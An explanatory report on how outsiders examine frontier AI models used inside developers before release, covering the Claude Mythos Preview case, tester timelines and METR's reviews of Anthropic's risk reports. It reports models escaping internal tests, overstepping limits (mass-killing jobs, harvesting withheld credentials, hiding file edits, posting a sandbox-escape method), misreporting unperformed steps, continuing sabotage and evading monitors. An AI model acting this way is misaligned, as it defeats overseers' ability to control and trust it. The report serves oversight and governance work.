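# Outside scrutiny of frontier AI models used inside AI companies before release

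## Internal deployment and the ways outsiders can examine it

Internal deployment is the use of an AI model for real work inside the company that built it, whether or not the company later releases it. The leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, use their newest models for their own programming and research, often weeks or months before anyone outside can use them. Some of those models are never released. An internal-only model is one that its developer is using or testing but that customers and the public can't access. Government institutes and non-profit groups examine advanced models, but mostly shortly before release, so a model can do a good deal of work before anyone outside the company has examined it.

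### From training to release or retirement

A developer first trains a model by adjusting its weights, the numbers that make it up. Training uses large amounts of text and then reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the company rewards successful attempts. Staff test unfinished versions along the way. When a version looks useful, some employees start working with it, then many. The company then either prepares a release or keeps the model back, as a research prototype or because a better model will soon replace it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides this process into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The main precaution during research is to contain models in sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments. During internal deployment, it is to test the model's alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developers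 intend) and watch its behaviour closely. After release, it is to protect against misuse and misalignment at scale.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that a company can train an internal model further, connect it to other systems and put it back to work at any time, so there is no obvious date for a report or an outside test. A company can also keep a model in-house for a long time. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) cites GPT-4, which OpenAI had for months before releasing it in March 2023. In August 2025, *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reported that OpenAI had launched GPT-5 while holding back, for months longer, another model that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

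Outside tests usually come late in the process, and sometimes after staff already have the model. The non-profit Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) records AI companies' answers to a question about this timing. One company answered "partial", explaining that outsiders had finished their tests for cyber-offence, situational awareness (roughly, whether a model recognises that it is being tested) and scheming (covertly pursuing goals of its own) before broad internal deployment. Another answered that outsiders finished only afterwards.

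Company rules have also tended to be tied to release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the company may not deploy a model with dangerous abilities at the "High" level until safeguards have reduced the risk. Safeguards are required during development only at the next level, "Critical", where they apply regardless of release plans. This requirement has had some practical effect. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI confined a model called Astra to more secure research environments because of preliminary evidence that it might have Critical cyber abilities, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September account of how its researchers use AI.

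### Two definitions

Researchers disagree on what counts as internal deployment. Stix and colleagues, mostly from Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, apply the term when a developer makes a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Charnock and colleagues, at the research programme MATS, reject the word "exclusively". They instead count a model as internally deployed when a developer uses it for "privileged tasks", meaning tasks that materially shape the company's AI research, development or operational infrastructure. These tasks include AI research, machine learning engineering, safety research, generating training data, evaluating models and maintaining core infrastructure.

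OpenAI's coding model Codex shows what the older, exclusive definition misses. OpenAI has disclosed, in a passage that Charnock and colleagues quote, that its research team used Codex to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. Before customers get a given version, such use counts as internal deployment under either definition. Once they have it, the exclusive definition no longer applies, even if OpenAI continues to use the same version on training runs with the same permissions.

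The definition by task also has a gap. If OpenAI's staff had given the unreleased mathematics model only competition problems, it would have performed no privileged task and would not count as internally deployed, yet a thief who copied its weights would have had a model ahead of anything on the market. Charnock and colleagues recognize this and would call such a model an "unreleased model", with related but distinct risks. They expect that a company will very likely use any model it keeps to itself for privileged tasks anyway.

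Their argument is persuasive about risk, since a model's permissions inside the company need not change on release day. But exclusivity matters a good deal for outside scrutiny, because outsiders need the developer's consent to question an internal-only model, whereas anyone can question a released one. It is therefore useful to call the model's work inside the company "internal deployment" and to reserve "internal-only" for the restriction on who can reach it.

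### What sets an internal model apart

A model used inside the company that developed it also differs from the product customers get. Stix and colleagues identify three differences: weaker safeguards, privileged access and privileged uses.

Companies train the models they sell to refuse harmful requests, and add filters, because strangers will use these models. Staff often need a version without these restraints, if only to find out how much harm the model could do. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, gives the example of "helpful-only" image generators in its January 2025 essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. These will make a photorealistic picture of any scene, without the public version's refusals, watermarks or filters. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* confirms that the models that broke out of the company's internal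 cybersecurity tests in 2026 had been running with reduced safeguards so that staff could measure the full risk.

Privileged access refers to the systems and data a model can reach. A customer's agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) works on the customer's files, while an agent inside the developer may be able to reach the company's code, its computing clusters, the systems that train new models and, in some cases, model weights. A mistake or hostile act in these systems can affect models that have not been built yet.

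The third feature, privileged use, makes such access dangerous even when nobody steals anything. Employees use internal models for AI research, and the results go into later models. Charnock and colleagues write that a model that was misaligned or compromised by an attacker could manipulate safety research, insert exploitable flaws into code, or poison the training data of its successors.

Internal models have these three features to varying degrees. A company can monitor its own agents more closely than its customers' agents, and OpenAI names close monitoring as its main precaution at this stage. But outsiders have little way to tell how well this monitoring works.

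When a product is on sale, outsiders can find faults without the developer's permission. Customers complain, journalists try to reproduce the complaints, and rivals and academics run their own tests and publish the scores. They cannot do this with a model used only inside the company, and rivals may not know that it exists. Outsiders must then rely on employees, who generally owe their employer confidentiality, and on whatever the company decides to publish. This can leave them with very little evidence. In September 2026 the programmer Willison (2026) had to guess when OpenAI's researchers first got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra, based on a chart of their daily spending on agents.

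### METR's argument against relying on tests before release

METR argues that a powerful AI model, unlike ordinary products, can harm the public before it has any customers. Manufacturers crash-test cars and check toys for choking hazards before sale because the main risk falls on the buyer. Testing an AI model before release makes sense on the same grounds, so long as most of the danger comes from malicious customers or mass adoption. METR gives three ways a model could do harm earlier.

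- Someone steals the weights, or the technical secrets needed to build a similar model, and uses them to do harm.
- Employees misuse the model for ideological or practical reasons, in secret.
- The model itself pursues goals that nobody intended. It might sabotage research, copy its weights off the company's hardware, or win human helpers by persuasion or coercion, and it might do so during training.

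Testing a model just before release does little to prevent theft, and it comes too late for misuse or misbehaviour that has already happened. Once training has produced the weights, they remain worth stealing even if the company withdraws the product, tells its staff to stop using the model and does no further training. METR compares such models to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, for which society demands strong security long before anyone uses them.

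METR considers testing before release necessary but insufficient. It also asks companies to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use at the latest, secure the weights before building more powerful models, monitor internal use, and publish their policies for managing these risks, including for models the public cannot use. It acknowledges that openness sometimes weakens security, since keeping a model's existence or abilities secret gives it some protection.

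METR overstates slightly when it claims that such testing "does nothing" to catch misbehaviour in internal use. Employees usually keep using a model after its release, so a late test is still relevant to that later use, and what testers learn about one model can help them guard against misbehaviour in the next. But METR is right about the weeks or months before the test. The third danger it describes was largely conjecture in January 2025 but no longer is. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of an internal test and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure, along with systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. That is earlier than the minimum METR had asked for, although OpenAI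 says it is still building towards a full "safety case", a structured argument from evidence about risk.

### How far research automation has gone

How much all this matters depends on how much of a company's research its models do. OpenAI has published the most detailed figures. Its paper *How agents are transforming work* reports that median use of Codex among the company's research staff was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. Until June, agents in the research organisation still ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By mid-August, OpenAI counted 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. The company also said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

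Running time is a poor measure of achievement. A follow-up on 18 November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated how often the agents succeed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results, with tasks grouped by how long a person would need for them:

| Human time needed | Completed unaided, March 2026 | Completed unaided, October 2026 |
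|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Between 1 August and 18 October, the agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for running and serving finished models. When the company asked researchers what they would give up to keep the agents, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its headcount. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that researchers would now lose a lot if the company paused internal use.

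OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the doubling in seven months does not mean that the models became twice as able. People who learn which jobs an agent does well tend to give it more of them. OpenAI also says humans are "still central to AI development", a phrase Udinmwen (2026) put in the headline of *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

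Even so, the agents do best at monitoring the training of new models, which is a privileged task on any reading of Charnock and colleagues' definition. The published rates do not separate work by internal-only models from work by models that customers also have, so an outsider would have to ask OpenAI for that breakdown.

### Forms of scrutiny, from weakest to strongest

Public summaries, such as OpenAI's figures on its own research, are the weakest form of scrutiny. The developer picks the questions, takes the measurements and writes the account. These summaries still have some value, because readers can look for inconsistencies and later hold the company to what it wrote. California now also requires large developers to publish how they manage the risks of internal use. But Charnock and colleagues concede that, even under their own disclosure proposals, a reader without access to the models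 and the systems around them can confirm little beyond what the developer chooses to reveal.

In a document review, an outside assessor (a person or body that the developer does not employ) questions the company's staff and examines written evidence, such as test results, incident records and descriptions of safeguards. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, for instance, Anthropic shared "pre-existing internal materials" and answered written and spoken questions. Papers that staff wrote for their own use are harder to make look favorable than a report meant for outsiders. The assessor still sees only the papers that exist and that the company shares, and may not be able to tell whether a reassuring test result reflects a safe model or a bad test.

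Query access lets assessors send the model prompts or tasks and see what it does, so they can repeat the company's tests and try ones the company never thought of. Anyone can do this with a released model, but the developer has to grant access to an internal-only one, as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI did for METR's assessment of their internal models in early 2026. How much assessors can learn depends a good deal on which version they get, which safeguards are switched on, and how long they have access. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than it would in ordinary use, and assessors can't detect this from its answers alone.

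A model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it answers or acts, may reveal things that its answers conceal. Developers commonly show customers only a summary of this text, or none of it. A summary can leave out a sentence in which the model notes that it is probably being tested, or considers hiding a mistake. With the raw text, meaning unsummarised and unedited, an assessor can check whether good behaviour came from good reasons. This is strong evidence but not conclusive, because a model's written reasoning need not match the process that produced its answer. Charnock and colleagues therefore want developers to report how well their internal models do on tests of whether the two match.

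On-premises access puts the assessor at the developer's offices or on its systems, so sensitive material does not have to leave. It is the only form of access that readily extends to the whole system around a model: records of its real work, the monitoring meant to catch misbehavior, and its permissions. David Rein of METR spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems to look for weaknesses, and found several new vulnerabilities. He could not have tried these attacks with only documents or a chat window. The drawback for the developer is that an outsider sees a great deal, so such visits tend to have narrow limits on subject and time.

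The order is only approximate. Query access, even with raw chains of thought, doesn't show how many of a model's changes to training code a human expert reviews, whereas a candid set of documents might. The timing of access can matter more than its depth, because an assessor who gets excellent access three months into internal use has missed those three months. The public may also learn less than assessors do, because developers often reserve the right to redact non-public information from an assessor's published report. Readers may then have to trust the assessor's conclusion without seeing the evidence for it.

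## Claude Mythos Preview: weeks of internal use before the announcement

Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale, because it was much better than earlier models at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), it could find tens of thousands of vulnerabilities, whereas Opus 4.6, the company's previous public model, had found about 500 previously unknown ones in open-source software. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos for six weeks when it was announced. The company described this period in a system card (a developer's technical report on a new model) and a risk report. Anthropic employees checked the model before their colleagues could use it widely. Outsiders also tested it before the announcement, but Anthropic doesn't say in its accounts of the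 main tests when they began or how long they lasted.

### From first use to restricted release

An early version of Claude Mythos Preview became available inside Anthropic on 24 February, according to the company's *System Card* (2026). In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues count at least six weeks of internal use before the announcement. The announcement came exactly 42 days after 24 February, which is consistent with their count.

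Some outsiders also had the model for part of that time. Anthropic's risk report, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), describes use inside the company followed by a release to "a small set of external customers". When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, its programme for sharing Mythos for defensive security work, it wrote that many partners had already been using the model for "several weeks". A critical online essay, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, quotes this passage. Mythos was therefore probably internal-only for less than a month of the six weeks it was in use before the public knew about it.

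The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and Anthropic gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's terms limited them to cybersecurity work. Amazon's cloud customers could use the model only if their organisation was on an approved list, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that about 200 firms had access by June. In the same month, Anthropic (2026) described a successor in two configurations, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 has extra safeguards, and Anthropic routes certain questions about cybersecurity and biology to another model instead.

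### A 24-hour check by Anthropic's staff

Anthropic had let staff use new versions of earlier models as soon as test results during training looked acceptable. Mythos improved so much in training that the company worried it might damage internal systems, so for the first time Anthropic held a model back for 24 hours before widespread internal use. During that day, only a small group could try Mythos, and Anthropic kept it out of tools such as Claude Code, which let a model act on a user's files and run commands.

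Staff from the alignment, interpretability and security teams ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. They replayed a week of real prompts from internal coding agents, checked for sandbagging (deliberately poor performance on tests), and examined a variant in which they had suppressed the model's awareness of being evaluated. Security specialists tried to get the model to steal model weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys, but it refused, even under pressure. The teams found no sign of coherent misaligned goals. However, the model was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks without a monitor noticing, and it sometimes reported steps it had not carried out. Research leaders reviewed the findings and lifted the block. Anthropic mentions no outsiders in its description of this review.

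The check missed the worst behaviour. Anthropic went on to record "a few dozen significant incidents" in internal deployment, nearly all of them involving early versions:

- A researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation job, and it shut down all similar jobs for every user, despite specific warnings to be careful.
- It posted internal technical material on a public web page when an employee had wanted it only for internal use.
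- It searched the memory of running programs for passwords and other credentials that staff had chosen not to give it, and in several cases got them.
- After finding a way to edit files it had no permission to edit, it made sure the changes would not appear in the version history.

In a separate behavioural test, a simulated user asked an early version of the model to break out of a sandbox and send the researcher a message. It did so, then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites without being asked.

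Such events were rare. Anthropic's automated monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it covered, and clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts. The company saw no clear cover-ups in the final version. But it admits it did not know the level of risk when it first let staff use the model, and some outside pilot users also received these early versions.

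Anthropic gives several reasons why the check fell short. Its automated tester does not imitate very long working sessions well, and much of the trouble arose in those sessions. Rare behaviour appears only in a large number of transcripts, a small group of testers cannot reproduce the variety of real work, and the one-day limit led testers to focus on the most blatant failures. An outside team would have needed more time and more realistic tasks to do much better. Anthropic says it will repeat the procedure for future models, with practice runs on earlier versions.

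### How staff used the model and what they gained

According to Anthropic, staff used Mythos heavily for coding, generating data and as an autonomous agent, in research, model training, security and product safeguards. People followed some of this work closely, but not all of it. Mythos could not manage access controls, but it had the opportunity to do most of the harmful things the risk report considers, including planting weaknesses in code and poisoning the training data of later models. The work staff gave it included privileged tasks in Charnock and colleagues' sense, which it was doing while still internal-only.

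Anthropic asked technical staff how many times more productive they were with Mythos than they would be with no AI help. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4. (A few very high answers raise a geometric mean less than they raise an ordinary average.) This figure comes from people's impressions of their own work, and Anthropic does not say how many answered. Because the comparison was with no AI help, the figure also doesn't show how much Mythos added to what staff could already do with Opus 4.6.

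Anthropic argues that a fourfold gain in productivity does not make research four times as fast, because researchers still need computing power to test promising ideas at scale. It puts the overall speed-up below 2×, and estimates that reaching 2× would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger. If progress grows as a fixed power of researchers' output, and a 40-fold gain doubles its speed, then the exponent is about 0.19 and a fourfold gain speeds up progress by about 30%. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as a sign that AI has begun to accelerate its own development dangerously.

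In a survey of 18 people about the model's strengths and weaknesses, one thought Mythos could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic did not hold follow-up conversations, but suspected they would have lowered these numbers, as they had for the previous model.

Anthropic had to explain a worrying acceleration in its index of benchmark scores, which had been rising between 1.86 and 4.3 times faster in the run-up to Mythos than before, depending on where one places the change. It attributed this to human research, after interviewing the people involved and confirming that AI had not significantly helped them. Anthropic called the interviews its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to substantiate publicly, because details of the research were sensitive. It gave external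 reviewers more detail, but everyone else has to take a central part of the argument on trust.

### Outside tests before the announcement

Anthropic gave Mythos to several outside groups, including government organisations, to test for dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons development, manipulation and loss of control. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and METR both tested it before release.

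The test most relevant to internal use came from a partner that Anthropic does not name. The partner received two unreleased versions of Mythos, with full access to their chains of thought, and ran them as research agents inside a simulated AI company. Neither sabotaged safety research unprompted. The partner then placed the models partway through tasks in which sabotage had already begun. The earlier version of Mythos continued it in 12% of cases and the later version in 7%, against 3% for Opus 4.6. The partner needed the chains of thought to find that, in 65% of the cases where Mythos actively continued the sabotage, its output did not match its written reasoning, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6.

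The result on continuing sabotage is hard to apply to real work, because a model would first have to begin the sabotage. Mythos's good behaviour is also less reassuring than it seems, because it may have recognised that it was being tested. When asked to tell real use from imitations of it, Mythos was right 78% of the time.

In another outside evaluation, Mythos worked on an unpublished machine learning problem and rediscovered four of the five key insights, while Opus 4.6 found two. Anthropic describes this testing as "severely time constrained", which limited the number of experiments the model could run. Anthropic had been using Mythos for six weeks before announcing it, so a longer outside test was at least possible, though the tester may have been short of staff or computing power.

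It is also unclear how closely the tested versions matched the one that partners received. Andon Labs, which tests how models behave when running simulated businesses, had only an earlier version, and Anthropic said it regretted not providing the final one. Epoch AI distinguishes an "early" internal version from the much stronger one that Glasswing participants got in April. METR also measured the early version, and added the result to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* on 8 May, a month after the announcement. METR publishes these figures only once a model is public.

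In its accounts of the tests for research ability, hacking and misalignment, Anthropic gives no dates and does not place any outside test before 24 February. On the published evidence, only Anthropic's own checks came before internal use.

### What the British and American governments received

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Mythos's hacking ability and published the results itself. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could do before April 2025. Mythos was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It completed the attack in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so AISI could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended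 one.

AISI does not say when it received the model, and the law firm Stephenson Harwood says only that AISI had "early access". By mid-May, about a month after its first results, the institute had tested a newer version, which completed the same attack in six of ten attempts and solved a second simulation that the earlier version had failed to solve (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

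In September, however, Anthropic declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), which cites the Financial Times.

American officials mostly received briefings at first. Anthropic told senior officials across the government about the model's full capabilities before the limited release, the Miami Herald reported. But two weeks after the announcement, the agency that defends US civilian infrastructure against cyberattack still did not have the model, although some other agencies were using it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the White House was negotiating for wider federal use while the administration was trying to blacklist Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In May, Anthropic briefed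 federal agencies' technology chiefs on defending against attacks that use such models, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026).

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is the US body that tests AI models, and it does so before public launch. Particle.news' digest *U.S. Will Test Frontier AI Before Release as Security Reviews Expand* reports that after Mythos, CAISI reached agreements with Microsoft, Google and xAI for early access to their models, including versions with the safeguards removed, and that it had already renegotiated older arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

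### How long outsiders had with other models

Some figures have been published for other models, and most of the recent ones are between a few days and three weeks. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects them from system cards and testers' reports. An AI model did the initial research. miclchen spot-checked and corrected it, and advises readers to check the originals. The main entries are below.

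| Model and release date | Outside tester | Time reported |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| OpenAI GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| OpenAI GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| OpenAI GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| OpenAI GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | about 1 week |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | access 7 days before release |
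| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI; CAISI | 8 days; 1 week |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI; CAISI | 3 working days; 1 week |
| Google Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | unnamed groups | "a number of weeks" |

Many developers publish no duration, so the table may not be typical of the industry. Counting from the date of access can also overstate the time available for testing. Still, a week is short for such testing. METR says measuring the length of task a model can complete typically takes at least one to two weeks. It has to set up secure access, adapt its software to the model, complete about 1,000 runs and have people check suspicious results for cheating. The European Union's code of practice suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Of the recent models in the list, only GPT-5, which METR received four weeks before release, comes near that.

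A short testing window can prevent an outside evaluator from giving a formal assessment, as happened with Opus 4.6. Apollo Research received a first version of the model twelve days before release and a second two days later. It gave no formal assessment because it expected that developing the experiments it needed would take a significant amount of time, according to the passage miclchen quotes from Anthropic's system card. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos less than three weeks after Opus 4.6 was released.

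### Companies' own rules for internal use

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked companies what safety testing they require before broad internal deployment. One said it had no formal requirements, and another said it required the same risk management as it does for external release. OpenAI pointed to the "Critical" threshold in its Preparedness Framework and said none of its models had reached it. The institute also asked what safeguards companies require for internal use. Two said they give staff only time-limited access to helpful-only versions, and only for a legitimate research need. One of these two also said it keeps records of all internal inputs and outputs for at least 30 days. These are the companies' own descriptions. One company, but neither of the two that limit access to helpful-only versions, said outsiders had finished all their tests before broad internal deployment.

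OpenAI's arrangements with outside testers assume that a model will be released. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that OpenAI by default provides models "intended to be public or production-ready", and gives deeper access where an evaluation needs it. Testers sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. Under one contract excerpt, the outputs of any model not yet released to the general public are confidential. A tester who found a serious fault in a model that OpenAI never released would therefore generally need the company's written permission to tell anyone.

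Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force when staff began using Mythos, requires the company to publish a discussion of how an internal model affects its risk assessment if the model poses "significant risks" beyond those of its public models. At a minimum, this covers any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The company has 30 days to publish the discussion, starting when it determines that a model qualifies. Anthropic states in the system card that the policy did not prompt its decision to keep Mythos from general sale.

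*Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* argues that Anthropic probably broke a related rule, which requires it to publish a risk discussion when it "publicly deploys" a significantly more capable model. Its launch partners had Mythos for weeks before a discussion appeared on 7 April. The policy does not define public deployment, so the argument depends on whether a private release to large companies counts. The essay is less confident that Anthropic broke the 30-day rule. If Anthropic had judged on 24 February that Mythos qualified, the discussion would have been due in late March, but the policy sets no deadline for making that judgement.

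That missing deadline matters more for outside scrutiny than the possible breach, because the company decides when the time limit starts. The rule can still eventually lead to public information about internal models. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered two such models, one of which was for internal use only and "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5".

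## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic published a risk report, a developer's written argument about how much danger its models pose, alongside Claude Mythos Preview. It has published several such reports since 2025 and has asked METR to check some of them. In these document reviews, Anthropic argues that some risk is low and gives METR a fuller version of the report than the public gets, and METR publishes an opinion on whether the argument holds. METR's task is narrower than it was for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed agents in use inside four companies, because here METR responds to an argument that Anthropic chose.

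Three of these reviews, from October 2025, May 2026 and October 2026, deal with different dangers, and METR had very different amounts of evidence for each. METR agreed with Anthropic's estimate of the risk in all three, but by the last one it did so largely for its own reasons.

### The pilot report on sabotage, October 2025

Anthropic's safety policy required the company to write an "affirmative case" once a model passed a certain capability threshold, identifying the main risks from a model with misaligned goals and explaining how the company had reduced them. No model had passed the threshold when Anthropic wrote its first risk report as practice. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, wrote that they knew of no such document from any other leading developer. They called theirs a "risk report" because they described the level of risk they saw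 without arguing that it met a standard set in advance.

The report was about sabotage, which Anthropic defined as "misaligned autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes". Anthropic claimed that the risk of sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, both already released, was very low but not negligible. The claim covered use by customers and by Anthropic's own staff. Most of the nine routes to catastrophe that the company considered involved its own work. For example, a model might deliberately do poor safety research, plant backdoors in code, poison the training data of later models, or keep unauthorised copies of itself running on the company's computers. Only two routes involved other organisations, namely rival AI developers and major governments.

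Anthropic relied on three general claims about Opus 4:

- It was unreliable at very complex tasks, especially those that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- On complex tasks it could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when told to.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one interaction to the next.

The official review began on 20 August 2025 and took about ten weeks. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared an unredacted draft, a draft critique by its own internal reviewers, sample data from its alignment tests, and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 fell below a threshold for dangerous autonomy. METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that METR's judgement would depend on, and Anthropic had to say whether it could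 confirm each one. METR wanted to know, for example, whether the model had abilities that appeared only with tools or settings METR didn't have, and whether Anthropic had ever seen the model underperform on purpose.

The most useful question on the checklist was about chains of thought. If a company penalises a model in training for writing about deception, the model may learn to stop writing such thoughts down while still acting on them. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the models. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

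Other answers were harder to check. Anthropic argued partly that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than its predecessors, and supported this with estimates of "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in training methods. METR could not verify these estimates directly. It also got permission to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's checklist answers, which is a good way to catch misleading answers, but it had completed only one interview when it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with Anthropic's.

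METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but had three significant disagreements with the final text, down from six in an earlier version of its review. It thought a model could act on bad goals almost instinctively, without reasoning about them in writing, and that Opus 4 might recognise tests more often than Anthropic allowed for. It also objected that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data, which depends a good deal on the company's own precautions. These disagreements did not change METR's conclusion, partly because earlier models had given little cause for alarm and partly because Opus 4's abilities were limited.

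Anthropic had also asked METR to comment on its redactions. These were fairly small and covered topics such as how the company filters training data and how its models differ between generations. Anthropic said it made them to prevent misuse and protect commercially sensitive information. METR accepted both reasons and judged that publishing the redacted passages would have had marginal or negative value for transparency or safety. It asked for a public summary of the redacted evidence on differences between models, because its conclusion depended on that evidence, and Anthropic added some detail. Anthropic also reviewed METR's text before publication, under a confidentiality agreement, and made no changes.

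Bowman and colleagues responded that they largely agreed with METR and the internal reviewers but did not endorse every concern, and that more time might have settled some of the disagreements. They said the exercise led them to substantially revise their account of the threats and to change training to keep models' reasoning honest and easy to monitor. Keeping it that way evidently remained difficult, as thezvi highlighted from Anthropic's August 2026 report that the company had exposed chains of thought to grading pressure "Quite a Lot".

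### Automated research, May 2026

METR next reviewed a sabotage report on a single model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) agreed in March that the risk was very low but not negligible, and noted some mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed. METR said its confidence came partly from the weeks the public had already spent using Opus 4.6 "without major incidents or dramatic new capability demonstrations", which is evidence that an internal-only model lacks.

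The same support mattered even more in the next review. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report included a section on automated R&D, the danger that a model could take over research and development in AI or another field and speed it up beyond anyone's control. The company claimed that Opus 4.6 and all less capable Anthropic models posed a very low risk of this kind of catastrophe. Internal use was central to the claim because Anthropic's main evidence was what its own staff thought the model could do in their jobs.

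METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* states in a footnote that neither the risk report nor the review applied to Mythos. METR had started work on 6 March, ten days after Anthropic's staff got an early version of that model. The review METR published in May therefore did not cover the most capable model that Anthropic's researchers were then known to be using.

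Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy were no longer informative because Opus 4.6 did too well on them. The company relied instead on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could, within three months and with modest improvements to the software around it, replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic reported that none of the participants thought so.

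METR found several faults in this survey. The lowest likelihood staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, the survey would have recorded a unanimous "unlikely", which would be weak evidence of a very low risk. Staff read in the title and opening lines that their answers would help the company decide whether to rule out ASL-4, a tier of its safety policy for more dangerous models. The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Anthropic contacted the five people who first gave answers other than "unlikely" to clarify, but did not contact those whose answers implied less risk. METR had no reason to think that anyone had pressed the five hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. Its own experiments on how AI affects programmers' productivity also made it doubt that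 people judge such things well.

METR raised two further objections to the logic of the argument. Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for every other field because it assumed models would automate AI research first. METR thought this was probably right but wanted to see an argument for it. It also pointed out that progress could become dangerously fast before automation was complete. For example, the pace could rise enormously if a model did all the programming, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people still chose the direction of the research.

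Anthropic gave METR a private supplement with the survey questions, an internal review of the report and some results from its monitoring for signs of accelerating research. In correspondence, it added examples of mistakes that Opus 4.6 makes. METR said this material lowered its estimate of the risk, but not enough for it to accept the report's conclusion. For that, it also needed its own test results for Opus 4.6 and the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model was automating a dangerous field. With Anthropic's original evidence alone, it "would likely disagree" with the conclusion. METR judged the conclusion correct but the report's evidence inadequate to establish it.

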